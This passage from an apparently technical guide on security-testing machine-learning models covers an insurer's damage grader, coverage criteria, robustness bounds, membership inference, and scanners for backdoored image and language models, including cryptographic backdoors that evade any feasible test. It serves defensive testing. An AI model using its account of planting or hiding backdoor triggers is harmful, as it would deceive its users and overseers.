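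Adversarial training can also make the model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, 30 robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same design. If the insurer grades 100,000 photographs a year and its model loses the same amount of accuracy, it will misgrade 8,500 more. In the earlier illustration, evasion cost the insurer €120,000 a year. Even if adversarial training prevented all of that, it would save money only if each additional mistake cost less than about €14. A damage grader could lose much more or less accuracy than the ImageNet models did, so the insurer would have to measure the loss before deciding.

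The insurer should therefore run Auto-PGD and a transfer test on each new version, which takes little staff time once the programs are written, and put more effort into testing realistic changes. Its testers can photograph the same damaged car from several angles, at dusk and in the rain, and check that the grade stays the same. They can also rotate and shift stored photographs automatically. Trying every combination of 31 rotation angles, 11 horizontal shifts and 11 vertical shifts takes 3,751 queries per photograph, which the insurer's own computer can easily handle. Generated pictures and photographs from old claims need a separate test of the whole claims process, since the grader may well grade them correctly.

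## Judging test results and deciding when to stop

A night of automated testing can produce tens of thousands of altered photographs, each with a grade from the insurer's damage grader. Someone then has to decide which grades are wrong and whether to run more tests. ETSI's report on security testing describes test oracles for judging the grades and adequacy criteria for deciding when to stop. An adequacy criterion measures how much of the model the tests have examined.

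### Oracles and their wrong verdicts

A photograph's original grade still applies after its colours change by a few levels, but a new or heavily altered photograph would need an assessor to grade it. ETSI describes four oracles that take less work than using an assessor, but each can return a wrong verdict.

A statistical oracle checks a batch of results against what the insurer knows about its claims. If 5% of claims are write-offs, a batch of 400 photographs should contain about 20. If the grader reports 35, the chance of an ordinary batch containing at least that many is about 1 in 900. The oracle gives this probability instead of a pass or fail. After a flood, though, the batch may really contain 35 write-offs, and the low probability would then wrongly count against a grader that classified every photograph correctly.

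Another oracle checks for NaN ("Not a Number"), the value a program produces when a calculation has no valid result. If the software divides a photograph's colours by its contrast, a completely black picture leads to 0/0 and four NaN scores. The oracle passes any other output, even when the grader rates a wreck as light damage with high confidence. It can also miss a NaN if it checks only the final grade. Every comparison with NaN counts as false, so a program that searches for the highest of four NaN scores may keep the first grade on its list.

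In differential testing, a test fails when the reference grader disagrees with the grader being tested, even if the reference is wrong. Suppose the insurer's grader is wrong on 5% of photographs and the reference on 10%, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 photographs, only the insurer's grader would be wrong on about 450, and only the reference on about 950. The insurer's grader would therefore be right in about two-thirds of these failed tests.

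A metamorphic oracle reports a failure when a relation is violated, for example when a photograph and its mirror image get different grades. It passes a model that makes the same mistake on both images. A model that graded every car as lightly damaged would satisfy all the relations suggested earlier for the insurer, since mirroring, rotating or cropping a photograph wouldn't change the grade and a second dent wouldn't lower it.

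The insurer can use these oracles to choose which photographs its assessors look at. The assessors should also check a random sample of the tests that passed to estimate how many failures the oracles miss.

### Counting neurons

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs, is as little help here as it was in fuzzing, so researchers count neurons instead. A neuron is a unit of the network that calculates one activation. Write φ(x, n) for the activation of neuron n on input x, T for the set of tests and N for the set of neurons. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold t:

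NC = |{n : φ(x, n) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

In a network with four neurons, one test activates neurons 1 and 2, and another activates 2 and 3. Together they activate three neurons, so coverage is 3/4.

ETSI prints a different formula, which, like the accompanying text, counts a neuron only if its activation exceeds the threshold in every test. Only neuron 2 meets that condition, so coverage is 1/4. If the insurer adds a test that activates only neurons 3 and 4, coverage is 4/4 under the usual reading but 0 under the printed formula. Under the printed formula, adding tests can never raise coverage, and an empty set of tests scores 100%.

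The error probably comes from earlier work. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) quotes the same "for all" from the paper that introduced the measure, although researchers generally count a neuron as covered if any test activates it. A contract that demands "80% neuron coverage according to ETSI" should therefore state the formula.

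A report of coverage should also state the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues rescaled the activations in each layer of ResNet56, a common image model, from 0 to 1 and measured coverage on unaltered test pictures. Coverage was 95% with a threshold of 0 and 1.3% with a threshold of 0.75.

Other criteria look at how high each activation is. The tester first records the lowest and highest activation of every neuron on the training data. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides this range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

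KMNC = Σₙ (number of sections of neuron n reached) / (k × |N|)

Boundary coverage counts activations outside the training range. If U neurons go above their range in at least one test and L neurons go below theirs, then

NBC = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training, k is 5, and four tests give activations of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. The first three tests reach two of the five sections, and the fourth adds the neuron to U because 12 is above its range. Many networks use neurons that never output less than 0. If such a neuron output 0 for even one training photograph, no test can take it below its range, so boundary coverage may never get much above 50%, however long the insurer tests.

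Surprise adequacy compares a test photograph with the training data. Its inventors reasoned that a good test should differ from what the model has already seen, but not so much that it is irrelevant. The tester lists the activations of a chosen set of neurons for each photograph and measures surprise in one of two ways:

LSA(x) = −ln f(x)

DSA(x) = dₐ / d_b

In the likelihood-based version (LSA), f estimates how densely the training photographs cluster around x. A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. In the distance-based version (DSA), dₐ is the distance from x to the nearest training photograph in the class that the model chose for x, and d_b is the distance to the nearest one in any other class. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) defines them this way. If the model grades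 a photograph "severe" and the distances are 6 and 5, the DSA is 6/5, or 1.2, and the photograph resembles another grade more than the one it got. To measure coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values into buckets and counts how many the tests fill.

### Evidence that coverage doesn't measure robustness

These criteria are useful for security only if higher coverage goes with fewer undiscovered failures or a more robust model. Three studies tested whether it does, and ETSI cites one of them when it warns testers not to rely on coverage alone.

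*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares coverage with robustness across 100 image models. The researchers trained 25 models on handwritten digits or the small pictures of CIFAR-10, then produced the other 75 by attacking each model in three ways and retraining it on the results of each attack. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Neuron coverage had a correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER score, an estimate of robustness. At −0.2, the model with higher coverage is the less robust one in 60% of pairs. Retraining that raised coverage did not reliably raise robustness either.

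This evidence against coverage is weaker than it appears, because Dong and colleagues ran the same test pictures on different models. Their main result is therefore about which models get high coverage, but a tester wants to know which of two test sets is better for one model. The CLEVER score is also open to doubt.

Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether test sets with higher neuron coverage fool models more often. They added a term that rewards activating more neurons to two standard attacks, then used these attacks to generate 2,095 sets of 100 test pictures for eight models, two of which steer cars. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success rate, only 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural; 44 of 64 correlations were in that direction.

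Part of this result comes from the design, because an attack that also has to activate neurons has less freedom to fool the model. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with no reward for coverage to 35% with the largest reward. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

Yan and colleagues used coverage as a developer would, repeatedly adding the 250 adversarial pictures that raised it most to a model's training data and retraining the model. Over ten rounds, coverage rose but robustness fluctuated. They also found that PGD fooled seven of the eight models more often than DeepHunter, a fuzzer guided by coverage, and did so with changes 3 to 100 times smaller.

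One experiment by Yan and colleagues is especially strong evidence against using coverage to decide when to stop testing. They adapted an attack to search for adversarial examples without changing coverage much, and it still succeeded almost every time. Coverage can therefore level off while many of the model's failures remain undiscovered.

For three models that read house numbers, retraining on pictures from coverage-guided tests raised accuracy on more pictures of the same kind by 5 to 7 percentage points, but accuracy under PGD stayed at about 1% or less. Training against PGD raised accuracy under PGD to between 45% and 51% but lowered accuracy on the coverage-guided pictures by about 5 points. The insurer should therefore retrain on the kinds of change it expects and not assume that this will protect against other kinds.

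Code coverage transfers badly from ordinary software to neural networks. A test that runs a new line of code usually makes the program do something it did not do before, but pushing a neuron past a threshold may not, because the model's behaviour depends on the pattern of all the activations. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions that coverage criteria define. It suggests that earlier tools found faults mainly because they searched for adversarial examples, rather than because they measured coverage.

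Researchers dispute even the original idea that code coverage is linked to software quality. Yan and colleagues treat the link as well established, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found no correlation.

### Newer criteria

Researchers have continued to propose alternatives. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes criteria that count clusters of activations, paths through several layers, or the nearest neighbours of a test input in the training data. One of the most prominent alternatives, Neural Coverage (NLC), dates from 2023. It measures how widely the activations in each layer vary, both individually and together, without using a threshold.

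Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC can't be used to decide when to stop testing. Their basic requirement is that adding tests to a set must never lower its coverage. Both NLC and the neuron coverage formula that ETSI prints fail this requirement. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activations. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding tests with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

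Under the proposed rule for NLC, the score is updated only when it rises, so the result depends on the order of the tests. Suppose four tests produce the values +10, −10, +5 and −5. Starting with +10 and −10 gives a score of 100, and the other two tests are ignored because they would lower it. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, which rises to 62.5 when the other two are added. In experiments on real models, order alone lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't set a target such as 90% of the maximum. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may still help a program search for varied tests.

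The best evidence for coverage now comes from measuring inputs instead of neurons. Kim and colleagues report that Input Domain Coverage, which reduces pictures to a few features and counts the combinations that the tests include, correlates strongly with fault detection. The insurer can apply a simple version of this idea without special software. If it distinguishes four camera angles, three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, five types of vehicle and four grades of damage, there are 720 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen photographs can cover every pair of conditions, such as a van at dusk or a write-off in the rain. Checking for these pairs will show the insurer which ones it has never tested, but it won't prove that the grader is secure.

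### Robustness as a reason to stop

ETSI proposes that testers stop when the model reaches a robustness goal that they set before testing. It doesn't say what the goal should be.

A model is locally robust at a single photograph x, with radius δ, if it gives the same class to every x′ within distance δ of x. The three-number classifier from the earlier example is locally robust at (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) for L∞ changes below about 0.083.

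Global robustness requires that, for any two possible inputs at most δ apart, the score for each class differs by at most ε. It can't require the class to stay the same across all inputs, because any model with more than one class has a boundary where almost identical inputs get different classes. ETSI notes that global robustness can be infeasible to calculate for large networks.

A Lipschitz constant gives one way to calculate such limits. It is the smallest number K for which

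‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, so it limits how steeply the scores can change. Dong and colleagues give a rule for an upper limit on K with the L∞ distance. For each neuron in a fully connected layer, add up the absolute values of its incoming weights. The largest total is the layer's constant, and multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a limit for the network.

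As an example, consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and two scores. The neurons have weights (1, −2) and (0.5, 1.5), whose absolute values total 3 and 2, so the first layer's constant is the larger total, 3. The scores have weights (2.5, −1.5) and (1, 2), with totals of 4 and 3, so the second layer's constant is 4. Between the layers, the network replaces negative values with 0, which can't increase a difference. The limit for the whole network is therefore 3 × 4 = 12.

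If every input changes by at most δ, each score changes by at most 12δ. The winning score could fall by 12δ while the other rises by 12δ, so the gap between them can shrink by up to 24δ. If the gap is 0.6, the predicted class cannot change while δ is below 0.6/24 = 0.025. For pictures with colour values between 0 and 1, that is about 6 of the 255 colour levels.

This guarantee holds against every attack within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but it is often much too cautious. In the small network, the gap between the scores has weights (1.5, −3.5), and the two neurons can change by at most 3δ and 2δ. The gap can therefore shrink by at most 1.5 × 3δ + 3.5 × 2δ = 11.5δ, and the class is actually safe up to at least 0.052. In a deep network, the slack multiplies from layer to layer, and the guaranteed radius can become too small to be useful.

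An upper limit on the Lipschitz constant calculated by multiplying the layers' constants depends on the number of layers. Two layers with a constant of 3 give 9, and ten give 59,049. ETSI's statement that the Lipschitz constant is in general independent of the number of layers is misleading for this limit. A smaller constant also doesn't necessarily mean a more robust model, although ETSI suggests that it generally does. Dividing all of a model's scores by 100 makes its constant 100 times smaller without changing any grade. The insurer therefore needs the ratio of the score gap to the constant.

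### Why a CLEVER score is only an estimate

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) avoids the multiplication by measuring slopes near one photograph. A program samples many random points around the photograph, calculates the gradient at each, and uses the largest values to estimate the steepest slope nearby. The estimated safe radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by that slope. If the gap is 0.6 and can shrink by an estimated 8 for each unit of change, the radius is 0.075. CLEVER estimates a local Lipschitz constant, although ETSI places it under the global one.

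The score can also be misread as a guarantee. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.1, the smallest harmful change is at most 0.1. For security, the insurer needs a lower bound, a size below which no change is harmful. CLEVER estimates that bound from samples, and Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

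His counterexample adds a staircase function to the input of an ordinary, fragile model, rounding every colour value to one of about 255 levels. Digital photographs usually have 256 colour levels anyway, so the model works almost as before. But the function is flat everywhere except at the jumps, and a random sample almost never lands on one. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of 0 and rates the model as extremely robust.

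CLEVER's theory covers only functions without such jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The ramp satisfies the theory, but samples can still miss it if it is narrow enough. He added that rounding inside a computer can accidentally flatten a gradient, and that CLEVER does not detect when this happens.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply by CLEVER's developers, uses the model's raw scores instead of its final probabilities, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. It also argues that sampling many points makes the method likely to escape a region where the gradient is masked, and it treats layers with jumps as a separate case. This addresses some of the accidental failures, but Goodfellow's main objection stands because the argument about escaping masked regions still depends on samples.

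The insurer could use CLEVER to compare versions of the damage grader that have the same design, but computing one score for a large image model took Dong and colleagues 12 hours on a graphics processor. If a score is unexpectedly high, the insurer should check for masked gradients.

### Formal verification and randomised smoothing

Formal verification tries to prove that no change within a budget alters the class. The simplest method follows ranges of numbers through the model. For the three-number classifier, s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, a budget of 0.05 around (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) gives the input ranges 0.45–0.55, 0.15–0.25 and 0.05–0.15. The lowest possible score is 0.9 − 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.2. This is above 0, so the car stays in the "light" class for any change within the budget.

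With more layers, the ranges become wider than necessary because the method does not track how the values depend on one another. A verifier can then return "unknown" for a photograph that is safe. An exact verifier avoids this by checking the on and off cases of each neuron separately, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. Yan and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, handled networks with 300 such neurons, while one of the image models that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested has 563,210. Later tools such as DeepPoly can verify larger networks by using approximations, but they return "unknown" more often.

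Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the model as a box that returns grades. The insurer adds random noise to a photograph many times, grades every noisy copy, and uses the most frequent grade as the answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the most frequent grade. If p is above 1/2, no change with an L2 distance below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

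The insurer can't know p exactly, so it estimates it from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25 and a few trial copies suggest "light damage". The insurer then grades 1,000 new noisy copies, and all are graded light. The insurer can now be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R ≈ 0.62. An attacker could concentrate a change of that size in a few pixels, but if it is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, each value changes by less than half a colour level.

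This guarantee is statistical and applies only to the smoothed model, not the original grader. If the insurer certifies the smoothed version but grades claims with the original because it is 1,000 times faster, the certificate does not cover those grades. The noise can also lower accuracy, so the insurer would have to train the grader on noisy photographs and measure how much accuracy it loses.

Both methods certify only that the answer is stable near a particular photograph. If the grader classifies a wreck as light damage, a verifier can prove that this wrong answer is also stable. The Shadow Attack, which ETSI includes among its test techniques, exploits this by making a larger but natural-looking change, so that the altered picture gets both the wrong class and its own certificate.

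Attacks and proofs are most useful together. Suppose the insurer takes 1,000 photographs that the damage grader classifies correctly and limits how much an attacker can change each one. Attacks fool the grader on 300 of them, a verifier proves 450 safe, and the other 250 remain unknown. Robust accuracy for this sample is then between 45% and 70%. The insurer can stop testing if its goal was 40%, which the model has met, or 75%, which it has missed. If the goal was 60%, the insurer needs stronger attacks or a better verifier.

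### Reporting what the tests found

In ETSI's general test methodology, the last phase of the test process covers checking the exit criteria and reporting. A report is useful only if readers know how much a clean result rules out.

Suppose testers make 300 random attacks on the damage grader and none succeeds. If each attack had a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

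p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. With no successes, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a success. If 3 of the 300 attacks succeed, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper limit is about 2.6%.

The limit applies only to the distribution from which the testers drew the attacks. If they rotated and darkened photographs at random, it covers only random rotation and darkening. An attacker who calculates gradients isn't drawing from that distribution and might succeed on almost every photograph. A low success rate per attempt also doesn't protect a system that lets an attacker keep trying.

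The tests also have to be independent. If the testers made 30 altered copies of each of 10 photographs, the copies of one photograph may all pass or fail together. In the worst case the testers have only 10 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 26%.

Oracle errors also affect the estimated rate of successful attacks. Suppose the assessors check the passed tests and find that the oracle misses one successful attack in five. The 300 clean results then put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of detected successes and about 1.2% on the true rate.

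Repeating a test until it passes makes the calculation invalid. If the insurer retrains the grader on the photographs it failed on and runs the same 300 tests again, a clean result may mean only that the grader has learned those photographs. The final test needs new photographs, and the testers should decide how many to use before it starts.

A drop in successful attacks from one version to the next may be due to chance. Suppose 6 of 300 attacks succeed on one version and 2 of 300 on the next. Two equally vulnerable versions would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time. Running the same attacks on both versions makes the comparison more sensitive, because testers can look at the attacks whose results differ.

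An entry in the insurer's test report might read: "We tested version 7 of the damage grader on 300 photographs of light damage, one per claim, drawn at random from claims not used in training. We gave each photograph one random rotation of up to 15 degrees and one random darkening of up to 30%. A failure was a grade of severe or write-off, as checked by an assessor. We fixed the number of tests in advance. There were no failures, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.0% with 95% confidence. We did not test gradient-based attacks."

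## Testing for backdoors, data leakage and model theft

ETSI's testing report mostly covers inputs that make a model give a wrong answer. An insurer that followed only that report could approve version 7 of its damage grader even if the model had a hidden trigger, revealed whose photographs it had learned from, or let a rival collect enough answers to copy it. To test for these problems, testers have to carry out all or part of each attack and measure how well it succeeds.

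In provision 5.2.5-4 of EN 304 223, ETSI recommends but does not require that developers evaluate a model's outputs to ensure that operators and users can't reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data. This evaluation covers data leakage and model theft, but ETSI sets no threshold for it. No provision mentions backdoors by name, so testing for them falls under the general requirement to assess a model's security before release.

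### Searching for a trigger in an image model

A tester who has never heard of the blue sticker can't look for it. But a backdoor gives the model a shortcut, a small change that moves almost any picture into one class, and a program can search for shortcuts. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Neural Cleanse*. For each grade t, the program looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to cover, and a pattern q to cover them with:

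x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · q

It adjusts m and q to minimise the average of ℓ(f(x′; w), t) over many clean photographs, plus a penalty for the size of the mask. The same small patch must work on all the photographs, whereas an evasion attack can use a different change for each one.

Suppose the smallest masks that make a model classify every image as light damage, moderate damage, a write-off and severe damage cover 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 60 pixels, respectively. The last mask is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual a mask is by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Here the median size is 950 and the median distance is 100, so the mask for severe damage scores 890/148 ≈ 6, above the usual limit of 2.

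With only four grades, the score is unreliable. If the smallest mask covered 500 pixels instead of 60, it would still score about 3, although a patch that size might be harmless. So the insurer should run the same search on several graders that it trained from other public models and compare the mask sizes. It should also search the downloaded model before fine-tuning, while it still has its original classes.

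The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme on finding backdoors, which it calls trojans. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report results from five rounds that tested how well trigger searches distinguish backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. The best search in each round had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

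These searches rely on the trigger being small and consistent, so they could miss a backdoor that responds to rain or to a certain camera angle. Some alarms are also hard to interpret. Reese and colleagues found that training without any tampering can create "natural" trojans when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. If most of the write-offs in the insurer's archive came from one salvage yard, the yard's logo might work as a trigger that a fraudster could use, even though nobody planted it.

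The insurer may be unable to remove a backdoor it finds. The IARPA programme left complete removal unsolved, so the insurer should switch to another model if it has one.

### Scanners for language models

A program searching for a backdoor trigger can change pixels gradually, but not words. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. The search also has to exclude words that naturally push a model towards an answer, or it will report them as triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive.

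BAIT, a scanner from the IARPA programme, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It gives the model ordinary prompts, adds one token from the vocabulary as the start of the answer, and checks how the model continues, repeating this for every token. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but if the token is the first word of a planted answer, a backdoored model tends to complete that answer whatever the prompt, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026).

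BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, and measured an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older search methods. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft report lower figures on their own backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). BAIT found 92% of the backdoors in one family of models, 77% in a second and 43% in a third, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

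The Microsoft team built a scanner that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write freely, under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It collects character strings that keep recurring in the results.
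3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the string while processing the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

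Two other approaches differ in the access they require. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only the model's text output. It feeds each answer back as the next prompt and checks whether the model happens to produce a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed the weights of clean models.

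| Test | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 with a fixed answer; 5 of 6 that insert insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Feeding answers back | Text answers | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds |
| Comparing weights | Weights of the suspect and of clean models | All in a run with 50 suspects | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after rescaling |

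The false-alarm figures come from very few clean models. With no false alarms in 13 clean models, the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The two false alarms in the weight comparison came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so a threshold set for one training recipe may not suit another. Rescaling the weight changes removed both alarms, but six models are too few to show how well the method would work on a public repository of models trained with unfamiliar recipes.

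If the rounds were independent, 100 rounds of the second test would find a trigger in a typical backdoored model about 89% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean models. These figures are based on average rates, and results varied by model. Both false alarms came from one model, and the detection rate on another was 7% per round.

All three tests do worse, or remain untried, on backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the starting point of Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only 1 of the 512 texts the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as any text implying that the year is 2028. Even though they already knew what each backdoor did, their methods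 worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

None of this gives the insurer a ready-made test. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files and that the company has not tried it on models that handle images. The insurer has files only for an image model. For the claims assistant, it can ask the supplier to run a scan and report which kinds of trigger the scan covered, how many clean models it was tried on, and how many of those it flagged.

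### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better scanners will not catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their first construction works on any model. The trainer adds a hidden part that checks each input for a valid digital signature. To change a grade, he faintly alters a photograph so that it encodes a signature made with his private key. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so a tester who only sends queries has no practical way to find even one photograph on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester can't look inside the model. Someone with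 the weights might notice the signature checker.

Even that inspection can't detect the backdoor in the second construction. The trainer uses the correct program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. A tester who has the weights and the training data still can't tell the result from a clean model in any feasible time. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, and in each case it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For models built on random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For networks with a single hidden layer, the problem is finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random graph. The insurer's image model has many layers, so the proof doesn't cover it, but that doesn't rule out a backdoor in it.

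Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, like the assessor who labelled scratched cars that had stickers as severe. The model has to learn the rule for the trigger from those examples. A defender with as many examples, correctly marked as triggering or not, can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

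This offers limited reassurance because the defender needs those examples first. The theorem applies to working out the trigger rule after an attack has been discovered, and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the attack. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly, which the publisher of a downloaded model could do.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to weaken a backdoor without finding it. A client could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that it followed the agreed procedure, but this is expensive and doesn't help with a model that already exists. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the client knows how much the trigger can change the input. Further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can persist through it. The insurer can guard against any trigger, known or unknown, by sending someone to look at the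 car before making a large payment.

### Was this photograph in the training data?

Membership inference works because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it was trained on. The simplest test flags every record with a loss below some limit, but it also flags photographs that are easy to grade and weren't in the training data. For example, any decent model that grades car damage will have a low loss on a photograph of a crushed car on a recovery truck, even if it wasn't trained on that photograph.

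Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore compare the model with others trained on similar data. The tester trains a number of reference models without the record and sees how confident they are about it. In the full version, the tester also trains models with the record and asks which group the suspect model resembles more. Confidence is measured on the scale

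φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded grade. Values on this scale roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean and a standard deviation describe them well.

The damage grader gives the correct grade for a photograph of a crushed car a probability of 0.98, so φ is 3.9. This is unremarkable, because reference models trained without the photograph average 4.0. For a photograph of an unusual vintage car, the grader gives the correct grade a probability of 0.90, so φ is 2.2. The reference models average only 0.2 on this photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.6, which puts the grader 3.3 standard deviations above them. A gap that large would happen by chance about once in 2,300 cases. The vintage car photograph was therefore almost certainly in the archive, even though its loss is higher than that of the crushed car photograph.

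The insurer can run this test more easily than an outsider because it knows which photographs it used. The test also shows which customers are most exposed, usually those with unusual cars.

### Counting false accusations

A tester could summarise the results as the share of correct decisions, but that hides the danger. Suppose a test flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, and the tester applies it to 10,000 of each:

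| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 9,900 |
| Non-members | 10 | 9,990 |

The test is right in 10,090 of 20,000 cases (50.5%), barely better than chance, but 100 of its 110 flags (about 91%) are correct. An attacker who acts only on the flags learns reliable facts about 100 people. Testers should therefore report the share of members flagged at a fixed, low false-positive rate such as 0.1%. Measuring that rate requires many non-members, because 1,000 of them would produce only one false flag on average.

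The 91% also depends on the groups being equal in size. If only 1 in 100 of the people an attacker tested had a photograph in the archive, the test would produce about ten false flags for every true one. A report should give both error rates so that readers can work out the result for their own case.

One defence puts a ceiling on these figures. In ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC (SAI); Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (2024), the committee recommends techniques such as differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. In its strictest form, with privacy parameter ε, it guarantees for any test that

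share of members flagged ≤ e^ε × share of non-members flagged

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can correctly flag more than 0.27% of training records. With ε = 8, the calculated limit is 298%, which rules nothing out because it exceeds 100%. A supplier that advertises differential privacy should state its ε and whether a "record" means one photograph or everything about one customer.

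### The dispute over tests on large language models

Training even one reference model for a commercial language model costs far too much for most testers, so researchers have tried cheaper tests that use only the probabilities the commercial model gives to a text. Several seemed to work well, but Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they barely beat guessing in most settings when the texts used in training and the texts not used came from the same source. Large models typically train on each text only once or a few times, which has little effect on the probabilities they give to it.

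The better results came largely from flawed benchmarks, which often took members from before a model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. A program can separate these groups by the dates and events they mention. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) did this without querying the model and outperformed published attacks on the same data.

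Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) then ran the version of the attack that needs more compute, training many reference language models of their own. The attack worked on language models, but its success remained limited in realistic settings. So neither the failure of low-compute tests nor a high score on a benchmark split by date shows whether a model leaks information about its training data. A sound test needs texts held out at random before training. Only the developer can arrange this, so the insurer can ask its supplier whether it was done.

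### Reconstructed pictures and memorised text

Model inversion works backwards from one of the damage grader's grades to a picture. The attacker starts with a grey image and repeatedly alters it to raise the score for that grade, while a second program keeps it looking like a photograph. For "write-off", the result is likely to be a generic wreck that identifies nobody. The same attack is more serious on a face-recognition model, because each class is one person.

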